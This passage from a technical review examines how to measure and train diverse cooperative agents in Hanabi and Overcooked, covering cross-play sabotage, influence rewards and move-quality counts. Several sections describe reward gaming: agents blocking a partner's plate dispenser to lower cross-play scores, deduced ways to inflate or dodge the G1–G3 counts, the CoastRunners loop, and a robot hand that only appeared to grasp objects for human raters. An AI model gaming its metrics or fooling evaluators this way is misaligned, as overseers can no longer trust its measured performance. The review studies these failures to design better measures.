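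Mixed-play works only if repeating the handshake lowers the agents' reward. If agents can signal each other without losing reward, they can identify themselves again at every step, including after the switch to self-play. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing such signals or penalising their use.

### Sabotage without a handshake

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that confusing an agent about its partner cannot solve the problem in general. Their argument uses a game in which one player chooses a row while the other simultaneously chooses a column, and both receive the payoff shown.

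| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two good conventions are A with C and B with E. Each earns 1 in self-play. In cross-play the players play A with E or B with C, and earn 0 either way. If the objective is the sum of the self-play scores minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the cross-play scores, a population of these two conventions scores 2.

Now let the first convention replace C with D. Its self-play score drops to 0.9, but a partner who plays B now gets −1 instead of 0. The objective becomes

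$$0.9 + 1 - \lambda(0 - 1) = 1.9 + \lambda$$

This exceeds 2 whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.1. But D is worse than C whichever row the other player picks, so choosing D is pure sabotage.

The players move once and see nothing beforehand, so there is no handshake to prevent and no evidence about the partner to disguise. Mixed-play could at most count the self-play score a second time with weight $\beta$, which would raise the threshold for $\lambda$ from 0.1 to $0.1(1+\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$, sabotage would still be the better choice for any $\lambda$ above 0.2.

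### Rational Policy Gradient

Lauffer and colleagues instead restrict which policies the search may choose. A policy $\pi_i$ is allowed only if it is a best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\exists\, \pi' \ \text{such that}\ \pi_i \in \text{BR}(\pi')$$

D is not a best response to any mixture of A and B, so this rule excludes it. C and E remain, because each is the best response to one of the rows.

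Their training method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces the rule by giving each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent learns only to score well. The manipulator is trained on the diversity objective and can influence the agent only by changing its own play. It calculates how such a change would affect the agent's next learning steps, then adjusts its play to steer the agent towards a different convention. After training, the developer discards the manipulators.

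The agents also spend a small share of their training, 10% in Overcooked, playing for the normal reward with the partners they will meet in cross-play. Otherwise, a manipulator could lower cross-play scores just by keeping its agent unprepared for anyone else.

In Cramped Room, the results looked like this:

| Method | Self-play reward | Cross-play reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
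| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

Rational Policy Gradient failed completely when low cross-play scores were the measure of diversity. But videos show that agents from the other two methods sabotage cross-play by blocking the plate dispenser, so their partner cannot finish a dish. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little genuine diversity to find.

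That conclusion may go too far. In the same kitchen, they used their method to search for weaknesses in a self-play agent that expected both chefs to circle clockwise. The search found a partner that circled the other way, and the pair earned only 4.6, so incompatible habits do exist there. The agents may have achieved a perfect cross-play score partly because they had learned to adapt to each other in the 10% of training they shared.

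The rule also has a gap, because a best response only has to do well in situations that arise with its chosen partner. An agent with a handshake that doesn't lower its reward is a best response to its own copy, however it treats strangers, so the rule permits it. In practice, the training method probably protects against sabotage better than the rule does, because it never rewards the agent for failing. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training ends with policies that satisfy the rule.

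The method is also slow. Minimising cross-play took about twice as long as ordinary training, and adding manipulators tripled that time. The researchers tested the method on small versions of Hanabi with three or four colours and did not run a study with human players.

### How often agents sabotage

Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, measured sabotage in a task where it is easy to recognise. Two particles must meet at one of four landmarks, and the game ends early if either leaves the area. They used each of three methods to train eight agents, one after another, and counted how many cross-play games ended this way.

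| Method | Games with sabotage | Self-play reward | Cross-play reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO (simple cross-play minimisation) | 59% | 2.12 | −130.65 |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 30.67 | −114.01 |
| XPM-Sim | 1.1% | 21.50 | −114.50 |

LIPO had the lowest cross-play reward and by far the most sabotage. XPM-Sim, the researchers' own method, extends the idea behind mixed-play. While CoMeDi switches to self-play at one random moment in a game, XPM-Sim uses a simulation to start self-play from any situation that has come up in cross-play, so the agent practises cooperating from many more situations.

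CoMeDi's first six agents never left the area, but the seventh did so in 17.5% of games and the eighth in 57%. The task has only four landmarks, each corresponding to one convention, so later agents had few or no new conventions left to discover. Sabotage may have been the easiest way to keep lowering the score. If so, asking for more variety than a task contains encourages sabotage, even with a method designed to prevent it.

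The sabotage test used the exact equations of motion. For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues replaced these with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. In Cramped Room, the resulting agents served 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play. Loo and colleagues present this gap as a sign of diversity. They did not measure sabotage in Overcooked because it is hard to define there. Lauffer and colleagues' videos from the same kitchen give reason to doubt that the gap reflects only different conventions.

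Sabotage in a training population does not always harm the cooperator trained with it. Loo and colleagues had 40 people play Overcooked with cooperators trained on populations from LIPO, CoMeDi and the world-model method, and all three achieved similar scores. Sarkar and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear advantage for CoMeDi, perhaps because the two teams trained their cooperators differently.

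### Describing strategies in words

A newer approach, in *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), avoids both action probabilities and cross-play. A language model writes descriptions of different ways to play, such as a chef who specialises in taking onions to the pot, and then turns each description into a program. *PopGen* measures diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the descriptions, so partners gain nothing by sabotaging games with one another.

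A developer could still game this measure, since nonsense descriptions can be very far apart. To prevent this, the language model produces more descriptions than needed and keeps the best, judged partly by whether a real player could plausibly play that way. This brings back a rough version of $p(\pi_n)$, the factor that cross-play minimisation leaves out, based on a language model's judgement rather than data about people.

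Teiletche and colleagues tested their cooperators with scripted partners in four tasks and recorded each cooperator's lowest score across partners. In Overcooked, their method averaged 31.2 and CoMeDi averaged 11.2, but their method's standard deviation across the five runs was 44.6. In two of the other tasks, cooperators trained with CoMeDi populations had lower worst-case scores than those trained with ordinary self-play partners.

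## How far agents use information from each other's moves

An agent can use a wide variety of actions and still ignore its partner. Siu and colleagues used two more information measures, instantaneous coordination and context independence, to find out how moves relate to a partner's replies and to the situation. Both come from research on artificial agents that invent their own signals.

### Instantaneous coordination

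Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two actions $A$ and $B$, it is

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often $a$ and $b$ occur together. If the actions are independent, the result is zero.

The partner in the earlier example hints red half the time and blue the other half. If the agent always answers red with its first card and blue with its second, the mutual information is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. If it follows this rule 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time, the figure falls to 0.368. If it ignores the hints, the figure is 0.

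Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used mutual information to define instantaneous coordination. Their agents could send symbols over a separate channel as well as act, so they calculated one version from symbols and another from actions. In Hanabi, a hint is itself a move, and a play or discard also tells the partner something. Siu and colleagues therefore treated every move as both an action and a message, and used a single formula:

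$$\text{IC} = I(a^A_t;\, a^B_{t+1})$$

Here $a^A_t$ is one player's move on turn $t$ and $a^B_{t+1}$ is the other player's move on the next turn.

Instantaneous coordination covers only neighbouring turns, so it can miss a hint that the partner remembers and uses three turns later. It also pools all situations, which can hide a real response. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case. In a simplified version, one player truthfully announces "left" or "right", and the other then chooses a side. Half the rounds reward matching the announcement and half reward doing the opposite. The second player always chooses correctly, so it relies on the announcement every time. But across all rounds, each announcement is followed equally often by either choice, so the instantaneous coordination is zero.

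The measure can also be positive when nobody is responding to a signal. When a Hanabi player spends the last hint token, the rules prevent the partner from hinting next, so the partner's move depends on the first player's. This may partly explain why even RandomBot scored 0.023 instead of zero. Estimating the probabilities from a limited number of games would also raise the score.

### Context independence

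Context independence measures how nearly each message stands for one fixed concept. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, define it as

$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} p(m^c \mid c)\,p(c \mid m^c)$$

where $C$ is the set of concepts and $m^c$ is the message that most strongly indicates concept $c$. The first factor is how often the speaker uses that message when the concept applies. The second is how often the concept applies when the speaker uses the message.

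Suppose two concepts, "playable" and "useless", are equally common, and a speaker can give a red hint or a blue hint. If red always means "playable" and blue always means "useless", every factor is 1 and so is the score. If the two meanings instead swap whenever the number of cards left in the deck is odd, a partner who knows this rule still understands every hint, but over many games each factor is 0.5, so the score is 0.25. A speaker that chose its hints at random would get the same score.

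In Bogin and colleagues' experiments, a speaker used symbols with no initial meaning to direct a listener around a small grid to collect coloured blocks. In one of the resulting languages, 7 always meant yellow, but the speaker used either 8 or 9 for blue. That language scored 0.74 for context independence. Bogin and colleagues also tested a speaker that gave each task its own fixed, random string of symbols. Listeners learned to follow these strings almost perfectly in tasks with eight colours and three numbers, but the strings scored at most 0.17 because no single symbol stood for a colour or a number.

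Bogin and colleagues treated a high score as good. Siu and colleagues did the opposite for Hanabi, because the game has only 20 moves and far more things worth communicating, so a move has to mean different things in different situations. Simulations in *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (Główka, 2023) support this reasoning. Pressure to keep the vocabulary small was enough to produce signals that were ambiguous out of context but still allowed near-perfect communication.

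Hanabi has no ready-made list of concepts, so Siu and colleagues generated one. They started with basic facts, such as the number of hint tokens left, a card's colour, or whether a player had just received a hint about it. They combined these into logical formulas using "and", "or" and "not", and sampled 500 of the formulas. They treated each formula as a concept, and the move an agent made while the formula was true as the message.

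### How the measures relate to ratings

Without RandomBot, context independence correlated negatively with the teamwork rating (−0.218), as the researchers expected. The fitted line falls about five rating points between the lowest score among the remaining seven agents, 0.103, and HolmesBot's 0.118. Siu and colleagues note that ratings seem to drop quickly and then level off, so a straight line may not describe them best.

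The low scores probably do not reflect hints with implied meanings. If they did, SmartBot, which uses human conventions, should score lower than OBL level 1, which takes hints literally, but SmartBot scored 0.105 and OBL level 1 scored 0.103. RandomBot scored lowest, at 0.101, which Siu and colleagues again attribute to its short games. But random messages can score as low as a clever code however long the games last, as the example with two hints shows. A developer who rewarded low context independence could therefore end up rewarding random messages.

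For instantaneous coordination, Siu and colleagues expected an inverted U. An agent that never responds to its partner should be a poor teammate, but they thought that very strong links between neighbouring turns would come at the expense of plans that take several turns. They therefore fitted a downward-opening parabola:

$$y = a(x+b)^2 + c, \qquad a < 0$$

With RandomBot excluded, the measure's correlation with the ratings was 0.332, the highest of any measure in the study. HolmesBot (0.450) and Any-Play (0.442) scored above the level people preferred, by about as much as RandomBot scored below it. Siu and colleagues suggest that these two agents rely on short-term coordination that people cannot understand.

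Instantaneous coordination fits only slightly better than action entropy (0.301), and the difference may come from the choice of curve. A parabola has one more parameter than a straight line, so it always fits at least as well. Like action entropy, instantaneous coordination separates the well-liked OBL agents from the rest. A smooth curve cannot explain why people rated OBL level 4 so much higher than Other-Play when their instantaneous coordination values are so close (0.329 and 0.357).

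### Why the peak is a poor training target

Siu and colleagues expect the position of the peak to change with the task and the team's strategy, which would make it harder for a developer to reward agents for getting close to it. Two people carrying a table have to respond to each other at every step, while two cooks preparing separate dishes may not need to respond for minutes. Even within Hanabi, a pair that treats every hint as an instruction to play immediately will have higher instantaneous coordination than a pair that collects several hints before playing, though either style could suit a person who shares it.

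An agent could also have the right value and still be a poor partner. If the earlier agent, which answers red with its first card and blue with its second, follows this rule 87% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, its instantaneous coordination is about 0.31, between those of OBL level 2 and OBL level 4. A person playing with it would have to work out an arbitrary rule, which the agent would still break on about one turn in eight.

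### Private codes

Rewarding as much mutual information as possible would be worse. Suppose a partner is equally likely to choose any of the 20 moves, and the agent answers each one with the next move on a fixed list. Each move determines the reply, so if all moves were always legal, the mutual information would reach its maximum of $\ln 20 = 2.996$ nats, more than six times HolmesBot's score. The agent would never consider its cards, and a person would see it answer a red hint by, for example, discarding its fourth card.

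Adding the game score to the reward would rule out this agent but still allow private codes that work. If red means "play your first card" and blue means "play your second", the code can raise both the score and the mutual information. Mutual information depends only on how often actions occur together, so if both hints are equally common, swapping their meanings leaves it unchanged. All 120 versions of a five-colour code can earn the same reward, and nothing pushes training towards one that a person might guess.

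*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) reviews evidence that the codes agents successfully use to communicate are often hard for people to understand. In one experiment, agents learned to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. They later did almost as well with images of random noise, so their symbols did not work like words for the objects in the photographs.

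In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) tried to train agents to agree on a code during each game instead of bringing a fixed one from training. A "teacher" first labelled a series of numbers with symbols while a "student" watched, then used a symbol to identify a number that the student could not see. Shuffling the symbols differently in every game improved performance with strangers. This works because the game has a teaching phase. Hanabi has none, so a team that used hint tokens to explain its code would have fewer left for hints about the cards.

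### Signals that nobody uses

A signal can also carry information without affecting the agent that receives it. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or what it does, from positive listening, in which messages change the receiver's behaviour. Context independence measures positive signalling, so a high score does not show that the messages affect the partner's behaviour.

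To demonstrate the difference, the researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which the players exchange messages and then each choose an action. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. They measured the mutual information between each agent's message and its own next action, then repeated the training with every message replaced by a random one before delivery.

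| Actions per player | Normal messages | Scrambled messages | Separate networks for messages and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.510 | 0.487 | 0.124 |
| 8 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 0.020 |

The agents' messages predicted their actions about equally well whether or not the partner received them, so the benefit of signalling cannot explain the link between messages and actions. Lowe and colleagues attribute the link to the agents' use of one network to produce both. As the network learned to choose actions, it sorted situations in a way that also affected the messages. With separate networks, the link almost disappeared.

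The researchers proposed testing for listening directly with a measure called the causal influence of communication. They keep the situation fixed, replace the message with each alternative in turn, and calculate how much the receiver's action probabilities change. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of test rounds in the games with two actions per player, and in 99.9% of rounds in those with eight.

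Siu and colleagues considered causal measures but left them out because using them would have required modifying Hanabi. A hint must be true and uses up a token, so replacing it with another hint changes what the partner knows about its own cards. The measure would not show whether a change in the partner's reply came from that literal information or from a convention.

### Rewards for causal influence

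Jaques and colleagues turned causal influence into a training reward. In situation $s$, agent $k$ receives

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(a^j \mid a^k, s)\,\|\,p(a^j \mid s)\big)$$

The first distribution describes what agent $j$ is likely to do given $k$'s actual action. The second is an average over the actions $k$ could have taken. The further apart the two distributions are, the larger the reward. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions within each situation, so unlike instantaneous coordination, it would detect the listener in the left-or-right example.

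The researchers added the influence reward to the ordinary one in games where agents collect apples for themselves but all do better if they cooperate. In one of these games, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements signalled to another agent the presence of apples that agent could not see. In a separate test, one agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either let it out or go on eating apples. Agents trained without the influence reward never opened the box, while those trained with it did so in 88% of games.

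Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence does not have to be helpful. A chef who keeps stepping into a colleague's path, for example, changes what the colleague does next. The researchers expected this to be less of a problem with messages, because the agents receiving them learned only from the task reward and had no reason to respond to useless ones. Consistent with this, agents that responded more to messages also tended to earn more across 100 training set-ups per game, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

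This protection disappears if the listener also earns a reward for responding. The 2025 paper *Wanting to be Understood* describes such a scheme, in which each agent is rewarded both for influencing the other and for being influenced. A shared reward for instantaneous coordination would have the same effect in Hanabi, because a player could earn it by following a meaningless code.

*PIMAEX* (2025) offers a partial remedy by multiplying an agent's influence on a teammate by the reward the teammate receives, so an agent's reward falls when its influence leads to a bad result. But agents that win games by using a private code would still earn a high reward.

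### Influence-based team steering

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use a more selective influence reward to train agents for the cooking game Overcooked. Their method, influence-based team steering, has three stages:

1. Train five teams with the ordinary reward, the influence reward and a bonus for differing from one another.
2. Train a network to recognise which of these teams the current game most resembles, based on the last 20 steps of play.
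3. Train the final agent with partners from the five teams, and give it a small bonus when the game begins to look more like those of a high-scoring team.

The influence reward does not count every change in a teammate's behaviour. At each step, the program identifies the action likely to make the biggest difference to where the players and objects are and who is holding what. It then checks whether a teammate takes that action within the next four steps. For a team of $n$ players, agent $i$ receives

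$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(q_{i \to j} - \omega_j,\, 0)$$

where $\omega_j$ is the predicted chance that teammate $j$ will take the action, based on the situation alone, and $q_{i \to j}$ is the prediction once $i$'s own action is known. If $i$'s action raises the chance from 30% to 50%, that teammate contributes 0.2 to the sum.

The four-step window matters because a teammate may have to walk across the kitchen before responding. In a three-player kitchen called Pipeline, where players must pass ingredients along a chain, extending the window from one step to four raised the average score by 31.7%. Extending it to seven lowered the score by 32.1%, probably because the program then gave agents credit for things their teammates would have done anyway. Instantaneous coordination has a fixed window of one turn.

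Sheng and Paleja also tried a simpler reward that gave a bonus each time one player put down an item and another soon picked it up. The table gives average scores over 12 training runs in two three-player kitchens.

| Kitchen | Standard training | With a handover bonus | With the influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 | 48.0 | 155.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 | 107.7 | 195.6 |

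The handover bonus made the agents worse. Sheng and Paleja report that it can trap agents in a loop of passing items back and forth without making any soup. The influence reward might also encourage some pointless exchanges, since a handover can prompt a teammate to act. The influence reward's small weight probably limits this, because the researchers set it so that the ordinary reward dominates once a team starts delivering soup.

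Thirty people then played with the finished agent and with agents from two methods that rely on diverse practice partners, MEP and GAMMA. Ten participants played one-on-one with each agent, and the other 20 played in pairs, with the agent as a third teammate. Nobody was allowed to talk. In the two-player version of Pipeline, teams averaged 251.4 points with the influence-based agent, 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. In a three-player kitchen where the players depend on one another for supplies, the averages were 479.1, 435.1 and 423.0, in the same order.

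Of the 12 comparisons, only these four showed statistically significant differences. Sheng and Paleja corrected for multiple tests only within each kitchen. With a correction across all 12, only the lead over GAMMA in Pipeline would remain significant.

The human study also does not show how much of the benefit came from the influence reward, because the final agent had the recognition network and the bonus for resembling strong teams as well. Tests without people isolate the reward's effect better. In these, adding it to a standard training method raised the average score in all 14 kitchens, although by less than 1% in one. In some kitchens where players can manage without much help, ordinary self-play did better still.

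Participants also rated each agent for trust, satisfaction, how smoothly the team worked and how fairly it shared the work. Sheng and Paleja report that the influence-based agent generally compared well with the other two, but give no significance tests for these ratings. In the three-player games, people still trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

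## Plainly bad and plainly good moves

An agent can score well on any of the information measures and still play terribly, because none of them depends on whether a move helps the team. The last three measures in the 2025 Hanabi study do depend on that. Siu and colleagues used dominance, an idea from game theory, to count moves that almost any player would call a blunder or an obvious success.

### Dominance

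Suppose an agent and its partner each choose a move, and the table gives the team's payoff.

| Agent's move | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

A pays more than B whatever the partner does, so A strictly dominates B. A pays the same as C if the partner chooses X and more if the partner chooses Y, so A weakly dominates C. In general, if $u(a,b)$ is the payoff when the agent chooses $a$ and the partner chooses $b$, then $a$ strictly dominates $a'$ if

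$$u(a,b) > u(a',b) \quad \text{for every } b$$

For weak dominance, $a$ must never pay less than $a'$ and must pay more for at least one $b$.

An agent can avoid strictly dominated moves without predicting its partner at all, which is useful with strangers. (Lauffer and colleagues' rule that a policy must be a best response to some partner excludes strictly dominated policies in the same way.) But over a whole game of Hanabi, hardly any move is dominated in this strict sense, because an odd move may be a signal that pays off many turns later. Siu and colleagues therefore judged moves one turn ahead and counted three kinds:

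- **G1:** discarding a card that the agent knows to be playable.
- **G2:** playing a card that the agent knows to be unplayable.
- **G3:** playing a card that the agent knows to be playable.

G1 and G2 are dominated moves on this short-term view, and G3 is a dominant one. The study expresses each count as a share of the moves in a game. Because a program calculates these rates from game records, "knows" can only refer to what the hints and visible cards establish, not what an agent infers from a convention.

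The case against G2 is the strongest. Playing an unplayable card loses the card and a bomb token, while discarding it would recover a hint token. G1 is less clearly bad, since the discard also recovers a hint token and the team may hold another copy of the card. G3 is the best move only if nothing else is urgent. If the partner is about to discard the only blue 5, giving a hint that saves it is worth more than scoring a point that could wait a turn.

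### Why people might judge one turn ahead

The argument for such a short horizon is bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited time, memory and computing power. A person who can't follow a partner's plan to the end of the game will judge each move by its visible effect now or one move later.

There is some indirect support for this. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people reasoned only a few levels deep about what others were thinking, and less deeply when they expected the others to be inexperienced. This kind of reasoning is not quite the same as planning a few turns ahead. In 2021, Siu and colleagues explained experienced players' reactions differently. They suggested that experts tend to decide by recognising a familiar type of situation, and can't use that skill when a partner's moves fit no familiar type.

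Participants in the 2021 experiment also made many complaints about individual moves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that strange or seemingly illogical moves damaged people's trust the most, especially when people couldn't immediately see any benefit. One participant watched the agent throw away cards after several hints about them and said, "I don't know what the point is."

### What the ratings show

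With RandomBot excluded, G1 correlated with the teamwork rating at −0.200 and G3 at 0.166. Both correlations have the expected sign but are small, accounting for 4% and just under 3% of the variation in ratings.

Correcting for disagreement between raters, as with action entropy, would bring the correlations with the agents' average ratings to at most about 0.60 in size for G1 and 0.50 for G3. Both are below the roughly 0.75 needed for significance with seven agents.

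G2 correlated with the rating in the opposite direction to the one expected. With RandomBot included, the correlation was 0.332, which would suggest that people liked partners that knowingly play bad cards. Without RandomBot, it was 0.058, which is indistinguishable from zero. Leaving out HolmesBot brought the p-value to 0.003, just above the study's threshold of 0.00278.

Siu and colleagues estimate that an agent's rating falls by about nine points for every additional percentage point of G1 moves. The seven agents other than RandomBot had G1 rates between 0 and 0.5%, so the predicted rating falls by only about 4.5 points across that range. A developer whose agent already has a rate of 0.1% could expect to gain less than one point by eliminating G1 moves.

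The low rates also make it doubtful that people were reacting to these discards. At 32 moves a game, a rate of 0.5% is one G1 move in about six games. If the agent with the highest rate played with people as it did with other agents, slightly more than half of its partners would have played all four games without seeing it discard a card it knew to be playable. The other half would each have had to rate it nine or ten points lower to produce the whole difference. It seems more likely that agents with high G1 rates also have other faults, such as ignoring hints, that participants saw more often.

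G2 moves were more common. The paper's text gives their rates as below 0.5%, but its results table lists 0.8% to 1.2% for most agents.

### What people complained about

The button for marking a questionable move gives more direct evidence, because each press refers to one move. G1 moves accounted for 13% of the complaints that followed a discard, and G2 moves accounted for 43% of those that followed a play.

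Both shares are far higher than chance would produce. Discards make up roughly a third of the moves in a full-length game, so even at the highest rate among the non-random agents, only about 1.5% of discards would be G1 moves. Complaints about RandomBot may explain part of the excess, but people evidently notice these moves and object to them.

The same figures show that the counts leave out many complaints. In 87% of complaints about a discard, the agent did not know that the card was playable. The participant, who could see the agent's hand, may have objected because the card was valuable, or because a hint had been meant to protect it. In 57% of complaints about a play, the agent could not be certain that the card was unplayable, and many of these plays were presumably failed gambles. An agent could therefore stop making G1 and G2 moves and still make all the other moves that annoyed people.

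These percentages also do not measure how often participants saw a G1 or G2 move without pressing the button, which would be a better guide to how much each kind of move matters.

### Ways to game the counts

G2 was distorted in the study even though no one had trained an agent to produce the distortion. RandomBot and HolmesBot had the lowest G2 rates of the eight agents, which Siu and colleagues attribute to their games ending early. A player that loses its third bomb after a few turns has received few hints, so it has had few chances to play a card against its own knowledge. This explains the perverse correlation in which the worst partner in the study had one of the best G2 records.

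The other ways to game the counts are deductions from how they work, since nobody has trained an agent on them.

G1 and G2 moves require an agent to know what it holds, so it can avoid both by never finding out. It can't stop a partner from giving hints, but it can play or discard cards before the hints add up to proof. In training, where the partner is often a copy of the agent, both players can also learn to give hints that never settle what a card is. Hints in a private code leave this unsettled automatically. If a red hint means "play your first card", the receiver has no proof that the card is playable, so wrongly discarding it does not count as G1.

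Cui and colleagues' sabotage experiments nearly demonstrated this. The agent trained against Color Bot ruined its games mostly through blind plays, which a count of G2 moves would not include.

If an agent makes the same number of bad moves in a longer game, its rate of bad moves falls. Expert Hanabi players already know how to lengthen a game. *Level 8*, a chapter on the end of the game in the conventions published by the Hanabi club H-Group, describes "burning" a hint. This means deliberately giving a useless hint, such as repeating that a card is playable, so that the team passes a turn without drawing from the deck. There are good reasons to do this near the end, but an agent could do it just to add harmless moves to the total.

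An agent that also has to score points can lower its rate only slightly by lengthening games, because the rules limit how long a game can last. A two-player team that scores all 25 points can take at most 71 turns (25 plays, 17 discards and 29 hints). Human games last about 65 turns, and stretching one to 71 would lower a rate of 0.5% only to 0.46%. A team that never played a card could last about 90 turns, but it would score zero.

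**Slow, explicit hints.** G3 has a different weakness. In a full game, the rate is the product of two fractions:

$$\text{G3 rate} = \frac{\text{successful plays}}{\text{moves}} \times \text{share of those plays that were certain}$$

A team that scores 24 points in 65 turns and is certain of half its plays has a G3 rate of 18%. A team that scores 20 points in 65 turns and is certain of 90% of its plays has a G3 rate of 28%. Rewarding G3 can therefore favour a team that gives two hints about every card over a stronger team that gives only one.

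OBL level 1, which takes hints literally, gives an idea of how many points this style of play loses. Hu and colleagues report that it averages 20.92 points in self-play, about three fewer than OBL level 4 in the 2025 study. But people liked the OBL agents. Of all the ways to raise these counts, slow and explicit hinting would probably bother a human partner least, particularly a beginner.

A cruder way to raise G3 is to end the game while the rate is high. An agent that plays two 1s it is sure of, then loses three bombs on blind plays, has made G3 moves on 40% of its turns and no G2 moves. Hanabi has only 25 successful plays to collect, so an agent can manipulate the rate but can't keep scoring indefinitely, as one did in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how that agent, trained on the game's points, circled in a lagoon and hit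 the same three targets every time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

### Sound moves that count as bad

So far the trouble has been bad play that the counts miss. They can also penalise good play.

H-Group's *Level 10* describes the Gentleman's Discard, in which a player discards a card she knows is playable. Suppose no cards are on the table yet, Cathy holds a red 1 that hints have fully identified, and Alice's leftmost unhinted card is also a red 1. Cathy discards hers. Alice reasons that Cathy would do this only if someone else held another copy, so she plays her leftmost unhinted card. The team still gets its point, and Cathy has recovered a hint token without risking an unknown card. By the definition above, her discard is a G1 move.

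G2 has a similar exception. In the Positional Misplay, a player deliberately plays a useless card from, for example, the fourth position to tell a teammate to play the card in the same position. The team loses a bomb, but near the end of the game a spare bomb may be worth less than the last point. Experts also sometimes pass up a G3 move. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* includes the Scream Discard, in which a player who could safely play a card discards a different one. When no hint tokens are left, this warns the next player not to discard an important card.

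These exceptions are probably too rare to have affected the 2025 results. H-Group says that a Gentleman's Discard often loses the team time, in which case it is worth making only if it brings some other benefit. Its examples mostly involve three or more players. But skilled people choose these moves on purpose, and a penalty on G1 and G2 would train agents not to make them.

A similar count went wrong in Go on a much larger scale. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used KataGo, a strong Go program, to check 200 games between professionals and 200 between AI players. A move counted as an error if it lost more than three points compared with KataGo's choice. By that count, AI players erred on 21.0% of moves and professionals on 5.0%.

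Two habits explain most of the gap. Many AI players maximise their chance of winning rather than their margin, so once well ahead they give up points to keep the position simple. When hopelessly behind, they often play on with desperate invasions where a professional would resign. Cerioli and colleagues recalculated the rates using only moves made before either side's chance of winning exceeded 90%. The AI error rate dropped to 2.1%, compared with 4.4% for professionals.

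The second comparison has its own bias. AI games tend to be decided early, so more of the remaining AI moves come from the opening, where professionals also make almost no errors. KataGo may also underestimate the errors of programs built like itself. But the reversal is large enough to show that a move can look like an error because whoever counts the errors is wrong about the player's goal.

### Move 37

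The best-known example of a good move that looked bad comes from the same game. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals. Its 37th move in the second game was of a type that players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players now regard the move as a reasonable option.

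Marc Lanctot, who was watching with DeepMind colleagues in London, remembers that they spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be. That was harmless because nobody in the room had to act on the move, whereas a Hanabi partner has to respond on the next turn.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory says people may praise such a move from an opponent but are less likely to celebrate it from a teammate. In the 2025 paper, Siu and colleagues treat this as a conflict between being a good partner and looking like one.

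The conflict is real, but the comparison with Go overstates it. Move 37 was strong whether or not Lee Sedol understood it, whereas many Hanabi moves work only if the partner understands them. If Alice has never heard of the Gentleman's Discard, Cathy has thrown away a good card and the team is worse off. When a move is meant to communicate, looking sensible to this partner is part of being sound. The two differ only when a move works without the partner's help, as when a player keeps a card because they have carefully counted what remains in the deck.

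Behaviour can also look better than it is. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it, as Dharna and colleagues recount. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Training an agent to avoid moves that look bad one turn ahead creates the same kind of pressure, because it favours harmful moves whose damage takes longer than a turn to show over those whose damage shows sooner.

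### Training such moves out, or explaining them

Siu and colleagues conclude that a developer should either train an agent not to make such moves or have it explain them beforehand.

G1 and G2 moves are easy to remove because a program can recognise both from the hints. In 2021, Siu and colleagues suggested a logic filter to stop learned agents from making "obvious" mistakes, or possibly a heavier penalty for "trust-breaking" moves. A filter is better where it is possible, because it removes the moves with certainty and the agent doesn't have to learn from a rare penalty. But every filtered agent has a rate of zero, so the two counts can no longer help a developer tell a likeable agent from an unlikeable one.

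The agent loses any strength that depends on moves people don't expect. For G1 and G2 in Hanabi, the loss is probably small, only a few expert signals, but it would grow if a developer also trained out everything else that puzzles a partner. Poker players once avoided very large bets, partly because they associated them with bad players. Dharna and colleagues quote Noam Brown, who led the team behind the poker program Libratus, as saying that the program made such bets when it beat top professionals in 2017, and that big bets then became much more popular in high-stakes games. A developer who had filtered out amateurish-looking bets would have removed one of the program's best tactics.

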